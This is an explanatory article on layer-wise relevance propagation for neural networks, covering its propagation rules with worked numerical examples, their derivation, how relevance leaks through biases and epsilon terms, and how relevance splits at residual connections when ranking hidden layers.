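# Layer-wise relevance propagation for ranking the hidden layers of a neural network

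## What it means for a hidden layer to contribute to a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It starts from the score the network gave to one answer, such as "cat" for a photograph, and divides that score among the neurons in the layer below, continuing layer by layer until it reaches the input. The result is usually a picture showing which pixels raised the score and which lowered it. LRP also assigns values to the hidden layers along the way, and one can try to use these values to rank the layers by how much they contribute to the network's predictions. How good such a ranking is depends heavily on what "contribute" means.

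### Neurons, layers and logits

A neural network consists of simple computing units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers that the layer below produces, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, which serves as input to the next layer. Training settles the weights and biases, so in a finished network only the activations vary from one input to the next. A common choice of function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. In symbols, neuron k has the activation

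aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from j to k, and bₖ is the bias.

A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. The last layer produces a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, such as each class of image or each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. LRP normally starts from the logit. Samek, Arras and colleagues interpret the logit as the total evidence for a class in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

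Many image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position, so a pattern such as a vertical edge produces the same response wherever it occurs. VGG-16, a standard example, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. Samek and colleagues calculate that it needs 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one small image.

In VGG-16, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Many later designs use residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block only has to compute a change to its input. The transformer, the design behind large language models, is a stack of such blocks. Each transformer block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small fully connected network, which works on each position separately. People who rank the "layers" of a language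 model often mean whole blocks, though some count the two parts separately.

### Attribution and the origin of LRP

An attribution method divides credit for an output among inputs, neurons or layers. In a linear model, the output is a sum, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, and the natural contribution of input i is its term, wᵢxᵢ. Samek and colleagues contrast this with sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes with the input, which is wᵢ. An input with a weight of 4 and a value of 0 has a sensitivity of 4 and a contribution of 0. The same input can matter for one prediction and not for another, so explaining a single prediction cannot establish that a feature is relevant in general.

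Each layer of a deep network mixes the activations below it and passes them through a nonlinear function, so the network is not a sum of this kind. Some methods try to get around this by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. Others change the input and record how the output changes. A third group, which includes LRP, runs a specially designed backward pass through the network itself.

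Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to explain image classifiers, which they complained acted as black boxes. A classifier could report that a picture contained a cat, but a person checking that decision would also want to know where in the picture the evidence was. For each image, they therefore gave every pixel a relevance score for how strongly it counted for the class (positive) or against it (negative), and displayed the scores as a heatmap. They applied the method to neural networks and to an older type of image classifier that was still popular at the time. The method can also help catch a classifier that is right for the wrong reason. Samek and colleagues, for example, recall a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs.

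LRP assigns relevance to hidden neurons because it passes through them on its way from the output to the pixels. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three input neurons, three hidden neurons and one output neuron. The output neuron's relevance is the output score. The relevances of the three hidden neurons must add up to that score, and so must the relevances of the three inputs. This property is called conservation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes the intuition that a neuron is relevant if it contributes to other relevant neurons.

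Bach and colleagues point out that conservation alone does not make relevance scores meaningful. They construct a formula that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no part of a picture classified as a cat could count against "cat". They also define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so a neuron's relevance depends on which propagation rule is chosen.

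Since 2015, researchers have found uses for the relevance values of hidden units themselves. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states that LRP can give the contribution of each unit in any layer, and *NERO* (2025) uses the relevances of neurons in the last hidden layer to recognise inputs unlike the training data. Comparing whole layers with one another goes beyond these uses and is less obvious.

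### Why anyone would want only a few layers

The most common reason for ranking layers is to save computation, especially in detectors. A detector is a small additional program that reads a network's activations to flag, for example, a likely mistake or an unfamiliar input. The simplest kind is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding what information a network holds and where, and how researchers then turned them into safety monitors. A monitor has to run all the time, so the amount it reads matters. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks*, note that a modern network's activations can easily exceed a million numbers. They compress each layer before reading it, and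 even then they suggest using a subset of layers to balance computation against information. For VGG-16, they still read 13 of the 16 layers.

Finding the right subset also takes computation. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), people choose layers either by a rule of thumb or by a sweep, which trains a separate probe on every layer and often at every position in the text. An LRP explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a ranking built from a few hundred explanations could find the subset with much less computation than a sweep, if it picked the same layers.

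Other people want to shrink the network itself. Pruning removes weights, neurons or entire layers, and quantisation stores numbers less precisely; both do more damage in some layers than in others. *SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) adds another use for ranking layers, which is protection against hardware faults. The standard defence is to do every calculation twice and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. With a trustworthy ranking, an engineer could duplicate only the calculations in the most important layers.

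Similar savings are possible in training. Someone adapting a large network to a new task may prefer to leave most of it fixed, or even freeze it entirely and train only a small classifier on top. Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the final layer* that this classifier often takes input only from the last layer, although they find useful information throughout the network. The choice of which layers to use as input or retrain therefore matters too.

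### Three questions in one

These users all ask which layers matter, but they need different answers. A detector needs informative activations. Someone pruning a network needs to find layers the network can do without, and may not care what information they hold. *ScopeSAE* (2026) shows how much the choice of criterion can change the result. It compares two methods for choosing which layer of a language model to search for interpretable features. One had learned to favour the layer whose activations were easiest to reconstruct, and it chose layer 3 in 99.4% of cases. The other used an attribution method tied to the model's prediction, and it chose layers throughout the model.

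"Which layers matter?" can mean any of the following:

- How much of the output score passes through the layer's neurons?
- How much does the output change if someone removes the layer's computation?
- How useful are the layer's activations for some other task?

A layer that copies its input shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that the last hidden layer of a network has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, and that the output neuron gives them weights of 2 and −1, with no bias. The neurons contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and 1 × (−1) = −1, so the logit is 5. Adding an extra layer just before the output, with two neurons that repeat the values 3 and 1, leaves the logit at 5. The neurons in the extra layer have relevances of 6 and −1, which sum to 5, so the entire score passes through this layer. Yet removing the layer and reconnecting the network does not change the logit. A detector would receive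 the same numbers from the copy as from the layer below, so if that layer were the best place in the network to detect blurred photographs, the copy would tie with it for first place.

LRP directly addresses the question about the output score because it divides up that score. But in a plain chain of layers, leaving aside any relevance that biases absorb, conservation means that the relevances in each layer add up to the whole score, so these totals cannot rank the layers. A ranking has to use some other quantity, such as how unevenly the relevance is spread across a layer's neurons, or how much of it passes through a block's own computation rather than the residual connection around it.

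Relevance is at best an indirect guide to the effect of removing a layer, which also depends on how the layer is removed. Bypassing the copying layer leaves the logit at 5, but setting its activations to zero takes the logit to 0, because nothing then reaches the output. Zeroing a block's own computation is less disruptive in a residual network, because the residual connection still carries the block's input forward. Any report of such an experiment, called an ablation, therefore needs to state what was removed and what replaced it.

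It is also tempting to generalise from the exact copy to the near copy, and to suppose that a layer which hardly changes its input must be dispensable. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, show that this can go badly wrong. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo barely alters the direction of its input, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66% on average across ten datasets. Their explanation is that later layers amplify a small change into a large one. (Their "layer relevance" means accuracy lost on removal, which is a different thing from relevance in LRP.)

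The opposite error, in which a score overstates the effect of removing a layer, is also possible. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer's output added directly to the logit of the model's preferred token, and then how far that logit moved when they replaced the output with one from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the replacement reduced the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though it could also disrupt later layers. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss. This result does not test LRP, because LRP relevance also follows the indirect paths through later layers. But LRP describes the intact network, and the compensation happens only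 after the ablation, so there is no obvious way for LRP to account for it.

LRP is even less a measure of how useful a layer is for another task. A relevance value is a share of one output score, and a detector that reads the same layer may be built for something quite different. In *DRIFT* (2026), for instance, detectors of false statements worked best when they read a language model at around layer 20 of 28, and got gradually worse in later layers. The model's next-word logit does not depend on that detector or its task.

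A layer's influence on the output can differ from its value for a detector even when the detector is looking for what the network computes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank background. For each layer, they tested whether a probe could read the count from the positions that contained shapes, and whether copying the activations at those positions from one image's run into another's would change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, yet copying could change the answer to the count in the image the activations came from. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but copying had no effect. This is one small network on artificial images, so the same pattern may not hold elsewhere. It does show that neither a layer's influence on the output nor its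 value for a detector can in general be inferred from the other. Someone who wants to use LRP to choose layers for a detector therefore has to train the detector on those layers and on others, and compare the results.

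## How relevance is passed back from one layer to the next

In the copying-layer example, a single set of weights connected the hidden neurons to the logit, so each neuron's relevance was its activation times its weight. In lower layers, a neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, each with its own relevance. LRP therefore needs a rule for splitting a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it, and a way to add up the shares each of those neurons receives.

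### Relevance and conservation

Let k be a neuron in some layer, j a neuron in the layer directly below, and Rₖ the relevance of neuron k. Bach and colleagues write Rⱼ←ₖ for the part of Rₖ that goes to neuron j, and call it a message. The messages have to meet two conditions:

- Σⱼ Rⱼ←ₖ = Rₖ: the messages from neuron k add up to its relevance.
- Rⱼ = Σₖ Rⱼ←ₖ: the relevance of neuron j is the sum of the messages that reach it.

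Now add up every message between the two layers. Grouping them by upper neuron gives Σₖ Rₖ and grouping them by lower neuron gives Σⱼ Rⱼ, so the two layers must have the same total. The relevance of the output neuron is the output score f(x), and repeating the argument down to the inputs i gives the formal statement of conservation:

f(x) = … = Σₖ Rₖ = Σⱼ Rⱼ = … = Σᵢ Rᵢ

*Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) expresses the same condition with a matrix. Each entry is the fraction of an upper neuron's relevance that goes to a given lower neuron, and a rule conserves relevance if every column sums to 1.

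### The basic rule, with a worked example

Before the ReLU, neuron k has the total zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ, to which neuron j contributes aⱼwⱼₖ. The simplest propagation rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × Rₖ

The propagation rule treats each neuron as a small linear model. Each input to neuron k receives a share of that neuron's relevance, Rₖ, in proportion to its contribution to the sum of the neuron's inputs. The ReLU needs no separate step because relevance passes through it unchanged. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, its share has the opposite sign to Rₖ, so negative relevance can appear at any layer.

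Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases. For the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the forward pass is:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(2 + 2) = 4
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) = ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) = ReLU(4 + 1) = 5
- g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂) = ReLU(4 − 2) = 2
- output = g₁ − g₂ = 5 − 2 = 3

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 3 at the output. The contributions to the output are 5 and −2, so LRP-0 gives

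- R(g₁) = 5/3 × 3 = 5
- R(g₂) = −2/3 × 3 = −2

In the next layer down, each neuron gets one message from g₁, whose total is 5, and one from g₂, whose total is 2:

- R(h₁) = 4/5 × 5 + 4/2 × (−2) = 4 − 4 = 0
- R(h₂) = 1/5 × 5 + (−2)/2 × (−2) = 1 + 2 = 3

At the inputs, the messages come from h₁, whose total is 4, and h₂, whose total is 1:

- R(x₁) = 2/4 × 0 + (−1)/1 × 3 = −3
- R(x₂) = 2/4 × 0 + 2/1 × 3 = 6

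The relevances in each layer add up to 3. h₁ gets zero relevance even though it has the larger activation in its layer, because it raises g₁ and g₂ by the same amount and the output subtracts one from the other. As long as all four hidden neurons stay active, the output is (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − 2h₂) = 3h₂, which doesn't depend on h₁.

### Why LRP-0 is gradient times input

Since h₂ = −x₁ + x₂, the output near this input is −3x₁ + 3x₂, and its gradient is (−3, 3). Multiplying each component by its input gives (−3, 6), the same relevances as LRP-0.

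The same is true of every bias-free ReLU network. Suppose that Rₖ = aₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ for each neuron in some layer. This is certainly true at the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. If neuron k is on, then aₖ = zₖ, so its message to neuron j is

(aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × zₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ = aⱼ × wⱼₖ × ∂f/∂aₖ

and zₖ cancels. If neuron k is off, it has no relevance to pass down and no gradient flows through it either. Adding the messages over k gives aⱼ × Σₖ wⱼₖ ∂f/∂aₖ, and by the chain rule this sum is ∂f/∂aⱼ. The formula therefore also holds one layer down, and so on to the inputs.

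This argument still holds when the network has biases, provided that zₖ includes them. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the products of gradient and input add up to exactly f(x). Adding biases generally makes this sum differ from f(x).

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result for a linear layer and notes that computing gradient times input directly involves no fractions, so no denominator can come close to zero. For activation functions other than the ReLU, LRP and gradient times input can differ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP is then equal to the input times a modified gradient, in which each neuron's slope is replaced by the ratio of its output to its total. For an active ReLU, the slope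 and the ratio are both 1.

Ranking hidden neurons using LRP-0 alone is therefore the same as ranking them by activation times gradient, and it has the gradient's weaknesses. In deep networks, the gradient can change erratically between very similar inputs, a problem called gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues find that this makes LRP-0 explanations noisy, and they would use the rule only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image network.

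### Rules that limit cancellation

Another difficulty is that a neuron can send down messages larger than its own relevance. In the example, neuron h₂ had a relevance of 3 but sent down −3 and 6, because its contributions of −1 and 2 partly cancelled. The closer the contributions come to cancelling, the larger these opposing messages become relative to the neuron's relevance. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, warn that in very deep networks such values can build up towards the limits of what a computer can represent.

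The epsilon rule adds a small positive number, ε, to the size of the denominator:

Rⱼ←ₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε × sign(zₖ)) × Rₖ

Here sign(zₖ) is 1 or −1, so ε always moves the denominator away from zero. All the messages from a neuron shrink by the same factor, so they no longer add up to Rₖ. They shrink most when zₖ is close to zero, which removes much of the relevance that would pass through neurons with weak or contradictory inputs.

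The gamma rule, from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gives extra weight to positive connections. With w⁺ for the positive part of a weight, meaning w if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the rule is

Rⱼ←ₖ = aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / Σₗ aₗ(wₗₖ + γwₗₖ⁺) × Rₖ

where l runs over all the inputs to neuron k, and the bias counts as one of them. Setting γ to 0 gives back LRP-0.

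The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Let zₖ⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron k and zₖ⁻ the sum of the negative ones, each including the bias if it has that sign. Then

Rⱼ←ₖ = (α × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / zₖ⁺ − β × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻ / zₖ⁻) × Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the one here. Both versions are still in use, so the same setting can appear with opposite signs of β in different papers. The most common choice, α = 1 and β = 0, uses only the positive contributions.

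The differences are easiest to see on a single neuron whose contributions nearly cancel. Suppose it has a relevance of 1, no bias, and two contributions, 10 and −9.

| Rule | Message to the input contributing 10 | Message to the input contributing −9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | 8 | −7.2 | 0.8 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
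| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The epsilon rule keeps the proportions of LRP-0. The gamma rule moves away from them as γ grows and approaches the positive-only rule in the limit. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule gives the positive side twice the neuron's relevance and the negative side minus one times it, however much the contributions cancel. But if all the contributions are positive, as they are for g₁, the second fraction becomes 0/0. If a program treats that as zero, the neuron passes down twice the relevance it had.

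The positive-only rule has no such trouble, as long as a neuron that is on has some positive contribution. Applied to the same example, again starting from 3, it gives

- R(g₁) = 5/5 × 3 = 3
- R(g₂) = 0/5 × 3 = 0

for the upper hidden layer, then

- R(h₁) = 4/5 × 3 + 4/4 × 0 = 2.4
- R(h₂) = 1/5 × 3 + 0/4 × 0 = 0.6

for the lower one, and finally

- R(x₁) = 2/4 × 2.4 + 0/2 × 0.6 = 1.2
- R(x₂) = 2/4 × 2.4 + 2/2 × 0.6 = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8

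for the inputs. The total is still 3 at every layer, but almost everything else has changed. Neuron h₁, which had no relevance under LRP-0, now has 80% of its layer's total. The relevance of x₁ is positive, even though a small increase in x₁ would lower the output. The positive-only rule follows the connections that support the output and ignores whatever counts against it, including the subtraction that made h₁ irrelevant. A neuron can thus go from last place in its layer to first when someone changes the rule, with no change to the network or the input.

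### Choosing the starting value

All these rules multiply Rₖ by fractions that depend on the weights and activations but not on Rₖ. For a given input, doubling the starting value therefore doubles every relevance in the network, and starting from two outputs at once gives the sum of the relevances obtained from each output separately.

The usual starting value is the logit of one class, with every other logit set to zero. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) runs VGG-16 on a photograph of a castle, and the logits are 11.029 for "castle" and 9.522 for "church". Starting from 11.029 explains the evidence for "castle". If the network misclassifies an image, one can start from the logit of the correct class instead to see what evidence the network detected for that class.

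Much of what supports "castle" in such a picture presumably supports "church" too. To explain why the network scored "castle" higher, one can start with 11.029 at "castle" and −9.522 at "church". The total is then the logit difference, 1.507, and relevance common to both classes cancels. With rules other than LRP-0, the result depends on where the subtraction happens. In the worked example, g₁ and g₂ could be the scores of two classes, with the output as their difference. Under LRP-0, starting with 3 at the output gives the same result as starting with 5 and −2 at the two scores. Under the positive-only rule, starting at the output gives input relevances of 1.2 and 1.8, while starting at the scores gives 1 and 2.

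Starting from 1 instead of the logit turns relevances into shares of the logit. For a single input with a positive logit, this doesn't change the order of the neurons. It matters mainly when averaging over many inputs, because inputs with large logits no longer count for more. Negative logits can reverse the signs of the relevances. For example, if a logit of −2 has contributions of 1 and −3, LRP-0 correctly returns 1 and −3 when it starts from −2, but returns −0.5 and 1.5 when it starts from 1, with both signs wrong. The positive-only rule gets the sign wrong when it starts from −2, because it gives the supporting input a relevance of −2. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn of this kind of reversal when people apply the alpha-beta rule at the output, where scores can be negative.

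### Carrying out the calculation

Montavon's tutorial reduces LRP-0, epsilon and gamma to a single procedure. A function ρ modifies the weights and biases: it leaves them alone for LRP-0 and epsilon, and replaces w by w + γw⁺ for gamma. Each layer then takes four steps:

1. zₖ = ε + Σⱼ aⱼρ(wⱼₖ), including the bias, which repeats the forward pass with the modified weights.
2. sₖ = Rₖ / zₖ, which divides each relevance by its total.
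3. cⱼ = Σₖ ρ(wⱼₖ)sₖ, which sends the results back through the weights.
4. Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, which multiplies by the activations below.

For LRP-0 between the two hidden layers of the example, z = (5, 2) and R = (5, −2), so s = (1, −1). Step 3 gives c₁ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 and c₂ = 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 3. Multiplying these by the activations 4 and 1 gives (0, 3), as before.

Step 3 has the form of a gradient calculation, which deep learning software already does for every common type of layer, so a convolutional layer needs no special code. The procedure must compute each layer's relevances before moving on to the next, so anyone who wants the hidden relevances only has to save them.

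Image networks usually contain pooling layers, which shrink the grid of activations by replacing each small patch with one number. Average pooling is an ordinary linear layer with equal weights, so the usual rules apply. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in the patch, has two conventions. Suppose a patch has activations of 4, 3, 0 and 1, and its output has a relevance of 8. Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all rule, which would give all 8 to the first neuron. Montavon treats the layer as average pooling on the way back, which would give the four neurons 4, 3, 0 and 1. Both rules conserve relevance, but the first leaves it much more concentrated, so a layer score that measures concentration will depend on which rule is used.

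Batch normalisation is another common layer. It shifts and rescales each neuron's total to keep values in a convenient range during training. Once training is over, the shift and scale are fixed. If m and v are the stored mean and variance for a neuron, and g and t the scale and shift that the network learned, batch normalisation turns the total z into g(z − m)/√v + t. (Software adds a tiny constant to v to avoid dividing by zero.) That is a linear function following another linear function, so one can merge the two into a single layer with new weights and a new bias:

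- w′ = (g/√v) × w
- b′ = (g/√v) × (b − m) + t

The merged network gives the same outputs as the original. Samek and colleagues describe merging the normalisation before using LRP, so that LRP is applied only to ordinary layers, ReLUs and pooling. In some networks, including one they study, the normalisation comes after the ReLU. It then has to be merged with the next layer up, because the ReLU separates it from the layer below.

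The normalisation can also remain a separate layer, and Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* includes normalisation among the linear layers that the generic procedure can handle, but this may change the relevance scores. Suppose that a neuron has contributions of 5 and −2, that batch normalisation adds 1, and that the result, 4, is also its relevance. With the layers merged, the positive-only rule gives the first input 5/(5 + 1) × 4 = 3.33. With separate layers, the sum of the two contributions, 3, first receives 3/(3 + 1) × 4 = 3, and the first input then receives 5/5 × 3 = 3. The two networks compute the same function, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of layer boundaries, which anyone comparing layers should fix first.

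### Where the rules come from

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive such rules from a first-order Taylor expansion. This expansion approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus, for each input, the slope times that input's distance from its reference value. If the function is zero at the reference point, only the input terms remain, and each can serve as the relevance of its input.

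Doing this for a whole network in one go works badly. A suitable reference point is hard to find, and the network is far from linear between that point and the actual input. When Montavon and colleagues tried it on a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a large part of the relevance went missing. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate expansion for each neuron. It assumes that the neuron's relevance is roughly its activation times a constant, Rₖ ≈ aₖcₖ. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear while it is on, so with ãⱼ for the reference value of input j, the message is simply

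Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼ − ãⱼ) × wⱼₖ × cₖ

Different reference points lead to different rules. In a bias-free network, setting every input to zero gives LRP-0. Shrinking all the inputs only part of the way to zero gives the epsilon rule. The neuron is still slightly active at that point, and its activation there equals the relevance that is lost. Lowering only the inputs with positive weights, until the neuron's output reaches zero, gives the positive-only rule. For h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) with inputs 1 and 2, this means lowering x₂ from 2 to 1 and leaving x₁ unchanged, which is why x₂ got all of the neuron's relevance under that rule.

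The same reasoning produces a rule for pixels, which, unlike ReLU activations, can be negative. If pixel i can range from lᵢ to hᵢ, the rule divides relevance in proportion to xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻, where w⁻ is the negative part of the weight. These shares are never negative. Samek and colleagues list the alpha-beta rule as having such a derivation only for α = 1 and β = 0.

Montavon and colleagues prove conservation for a network with a single layer of ReLUs and no positive biases. For deeper networks, conservation depends on the assumption that cₖ is constant. Samek and colleagues argue that cₖ varies little because it depends on the activations only through nested sums. Their argument makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

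### Different rules at different depths

Different layers can use different rules, and by the late 2010s many people were combining rules in this way. The standard composite scheme for an image network used LRP-0 or epsilon in the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta or gamma in the convolutional layers, and either the rule for pixels or the flat rule at the input. The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Zennit, a software package for LRP, includes a composite scheme of this kind called EpsilonPlusFlat.

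Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the recipe in 2019, when support for it was still based on how the heatmaps looked. They used VGG-16 on 50,000 images from ImageNet and a shallower network on about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC. The images came with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, and for each explanation the researchers measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the box. The table gives the averages for all objects and for small ones, whose boxes covered at most a quarter of the image.

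| Rules | Pascal VOC, all | Pascal VOC, small | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat rule at the input) | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Positive-only throughout | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 | 0.128 |

The composite scheme did better than either single rule in every column. LRP-0 was the weaker single rule on ImageNet, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute to gradient shattering in the deeper network. The positive-only rule did worse on Pascal VOC, where one image often contains several kinds of object. It tended to highlight all of them, whichever class it was supposed to explain.

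A score like this is fair only if the network relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested this and found that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background. This supports using the score to test heatmaps, but it is weaker support for using the same propagation scheme to rank hidden layers, because the score measures only where relevance ends up in the image. Samek and colleagues give a reason for caution, reporting that the positive-only rule is not selective enough for typical image heatmaps but worked very well when researchers used relevance to decide which parts of an image network to prune.

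### Where relevance leaks

Conservation is exact in the worked example because it has no biases and no epsilon. Real networks nearly always have biases. Under LRP-0, Bach and colleagues show that the messages from neuron k add up to

Rₖ × (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

and the bias takes the rest. Suppose that h₂ still had a relevance of 3 and contributions of −1 and 2, but also a bias of 1. Its total would be 2, and it would send down −1/2 × 3 = −1.5 and 2/2 × 3 = 3, which add up to 1.5. Half of the relevance has leaked. With a bias of −0.5 the total would be 0.5, and the messages would be −6 and 12, which add up to 6. Here the lower layer receives twice as much as h₂ had, so a bias can also add relevance on the way down.

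Bach and colleagues mention dividing the bias's share among the inputs as a fix. The totals then match again, but an equal division gives some relevance even to inputs with an activation of zero. The problem is smaller under the positive-only rule, which drops negative biases along with all other negative contributions, so only positive biases absorb relevance.

With the epsilon rule, when zₖ is positive, the messages add up to Rₖ × (1 − (bₖ + ε)/(zₖ + ε)). If there is no bias, the fraction lost is ε/(zₖ + ε). This is negligible when ε only prevents division by zero, but people often make ε much larger to get cleaner heatmaps. For the middle layers of VGG-16, Montavon's code sets ε to a quarter of the typical (root-mean-square) size of the totals in each layer. A neuron with a total of exactly that size loses 0.25/1.25, or a fifth, of its relevance. The code applies this setting to six convolutional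 and two pooling layers in a row, and losing a fifth at each would leave 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the relevance that entered them. Neurons with larger totals lose less, so the actual figure varies from image to image. A layer near the input can therefore have much less total relevance than one near the output just because there are more epsilon terms above it.

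## Relevance in residual networks and transformers

Layers cannot be ranked by their total relevance, because conservation keeps that total the same from layer to layer. In a residual network, however, relevance can also propagate backward through the residual connection, bypassing the block, so the amount that passes through the block can differ between blocks.

### Where a residual connection rejoins its block

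Let h be the input of a block and F the numbers that the block computes from it. The network passes their sum on to the next block, neuron by neuron:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ + Fⱼ

This addition is a small linear layer in which both weights are 1, so the basic rule applies. If neuron h′ⱼ has relevance Rⱼ, then

- hⱼ / (hⱼ + Fⱼ) × Rⱼ goes to the residual connection, and
- Fⱼ / (hⱼ + Fⱼ) × Rⱼ goes to the block.

The block's branch relevance is the relevance its branch receives, summed over all neurons and, in a transformer, over all positions in the text.

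This relevance then passes down through the block's own layers to h, where it joins the relevance that took the residual connection. A program has to wait for both before going further. The LRP program in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) normally does this by processing a step only once relevance has arrived from everything that uses the step's output.

Suppose a residual block with two neurons has inputs 3 and 10 and computes 1 and −9 from them. Adding these values to the inputs gives sums of 4 and 1. Suppose the relevances of these sums are 8 and 1, respectively.

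| | Input | Block's output | Sum | Relevance of the sum | To the residual connection | To the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 10 | −9 | 1 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 16 | −7 |

The branch relevance is −7. After it passes through the block, adding it to the 16 gives 9 again, so relevance measured between blocks always adds up to the whole score. The negative sign means the block lowers this score, mostly by cancelling what neuron 2 carried in. The block may still be essential, for instance if it lowers the scores of wrong answers even more.

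Splitting relevance equally between the two sides, instead of proportionally, would also conserve it. But every block would then have a branch relevance of half the output score, whatever it computed, which would make branch relevance as useless for ranking as the totals are.

### Two blocks that copy their input

Consider a network with one neuron per layer and two blocks, each of which adds a copy of its input. The input is h₀ = 1. The first block adds 1, so h₁ = 2, and the second adds 2, so the output is h₂ = 4.

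The backward pass starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. Half of h₂ came from the second block, so that block has a branch relevance of 2 and the residual connection gets the other 2. Both are passed back to h₁ and added, giving it a relevance of 4. Half of h₁ came from the first block, so that block's branch relevance is also 2.

One can also split the output of 4 into direct contributions of 1 from the input, 1 from the first block and 2 from the second. This split ignores that the second block could add 2 only because the first block had already doubled the value passed to it.

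Removing a block here means setting its computation to zero and leaving the residual connection in place. Without the first block, h₁ is 1 and the output is 2. Without the second block, the output equals h₁, which is 2. Removing either block lowers the output by 2, which matches the branch relevances but not the direct contributions.

The match is exact because this network is linear. Under LRP-0, branch relevance is the block's output multiplied by the gradient of the score with respect to that output. In a linear network, this product equals the drop in the score when the block's output is set to zero. If the network has nonlinear steps, the product is only a first-order estimate of that drop, and ablation studies on real language models are needed to test its accuracy.

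The difference between branch relevance and direct contribution becomes clearer from the routes through the network. There are four ways from h₀ to the output, and each carries 1:

| Route | Amount | Blocks crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Around both blocks | 1 | None |
| Through the first, around the second | 1 | First |
| Around the first, through the second | 1 | Second |
| Through both | 1 | First and second |

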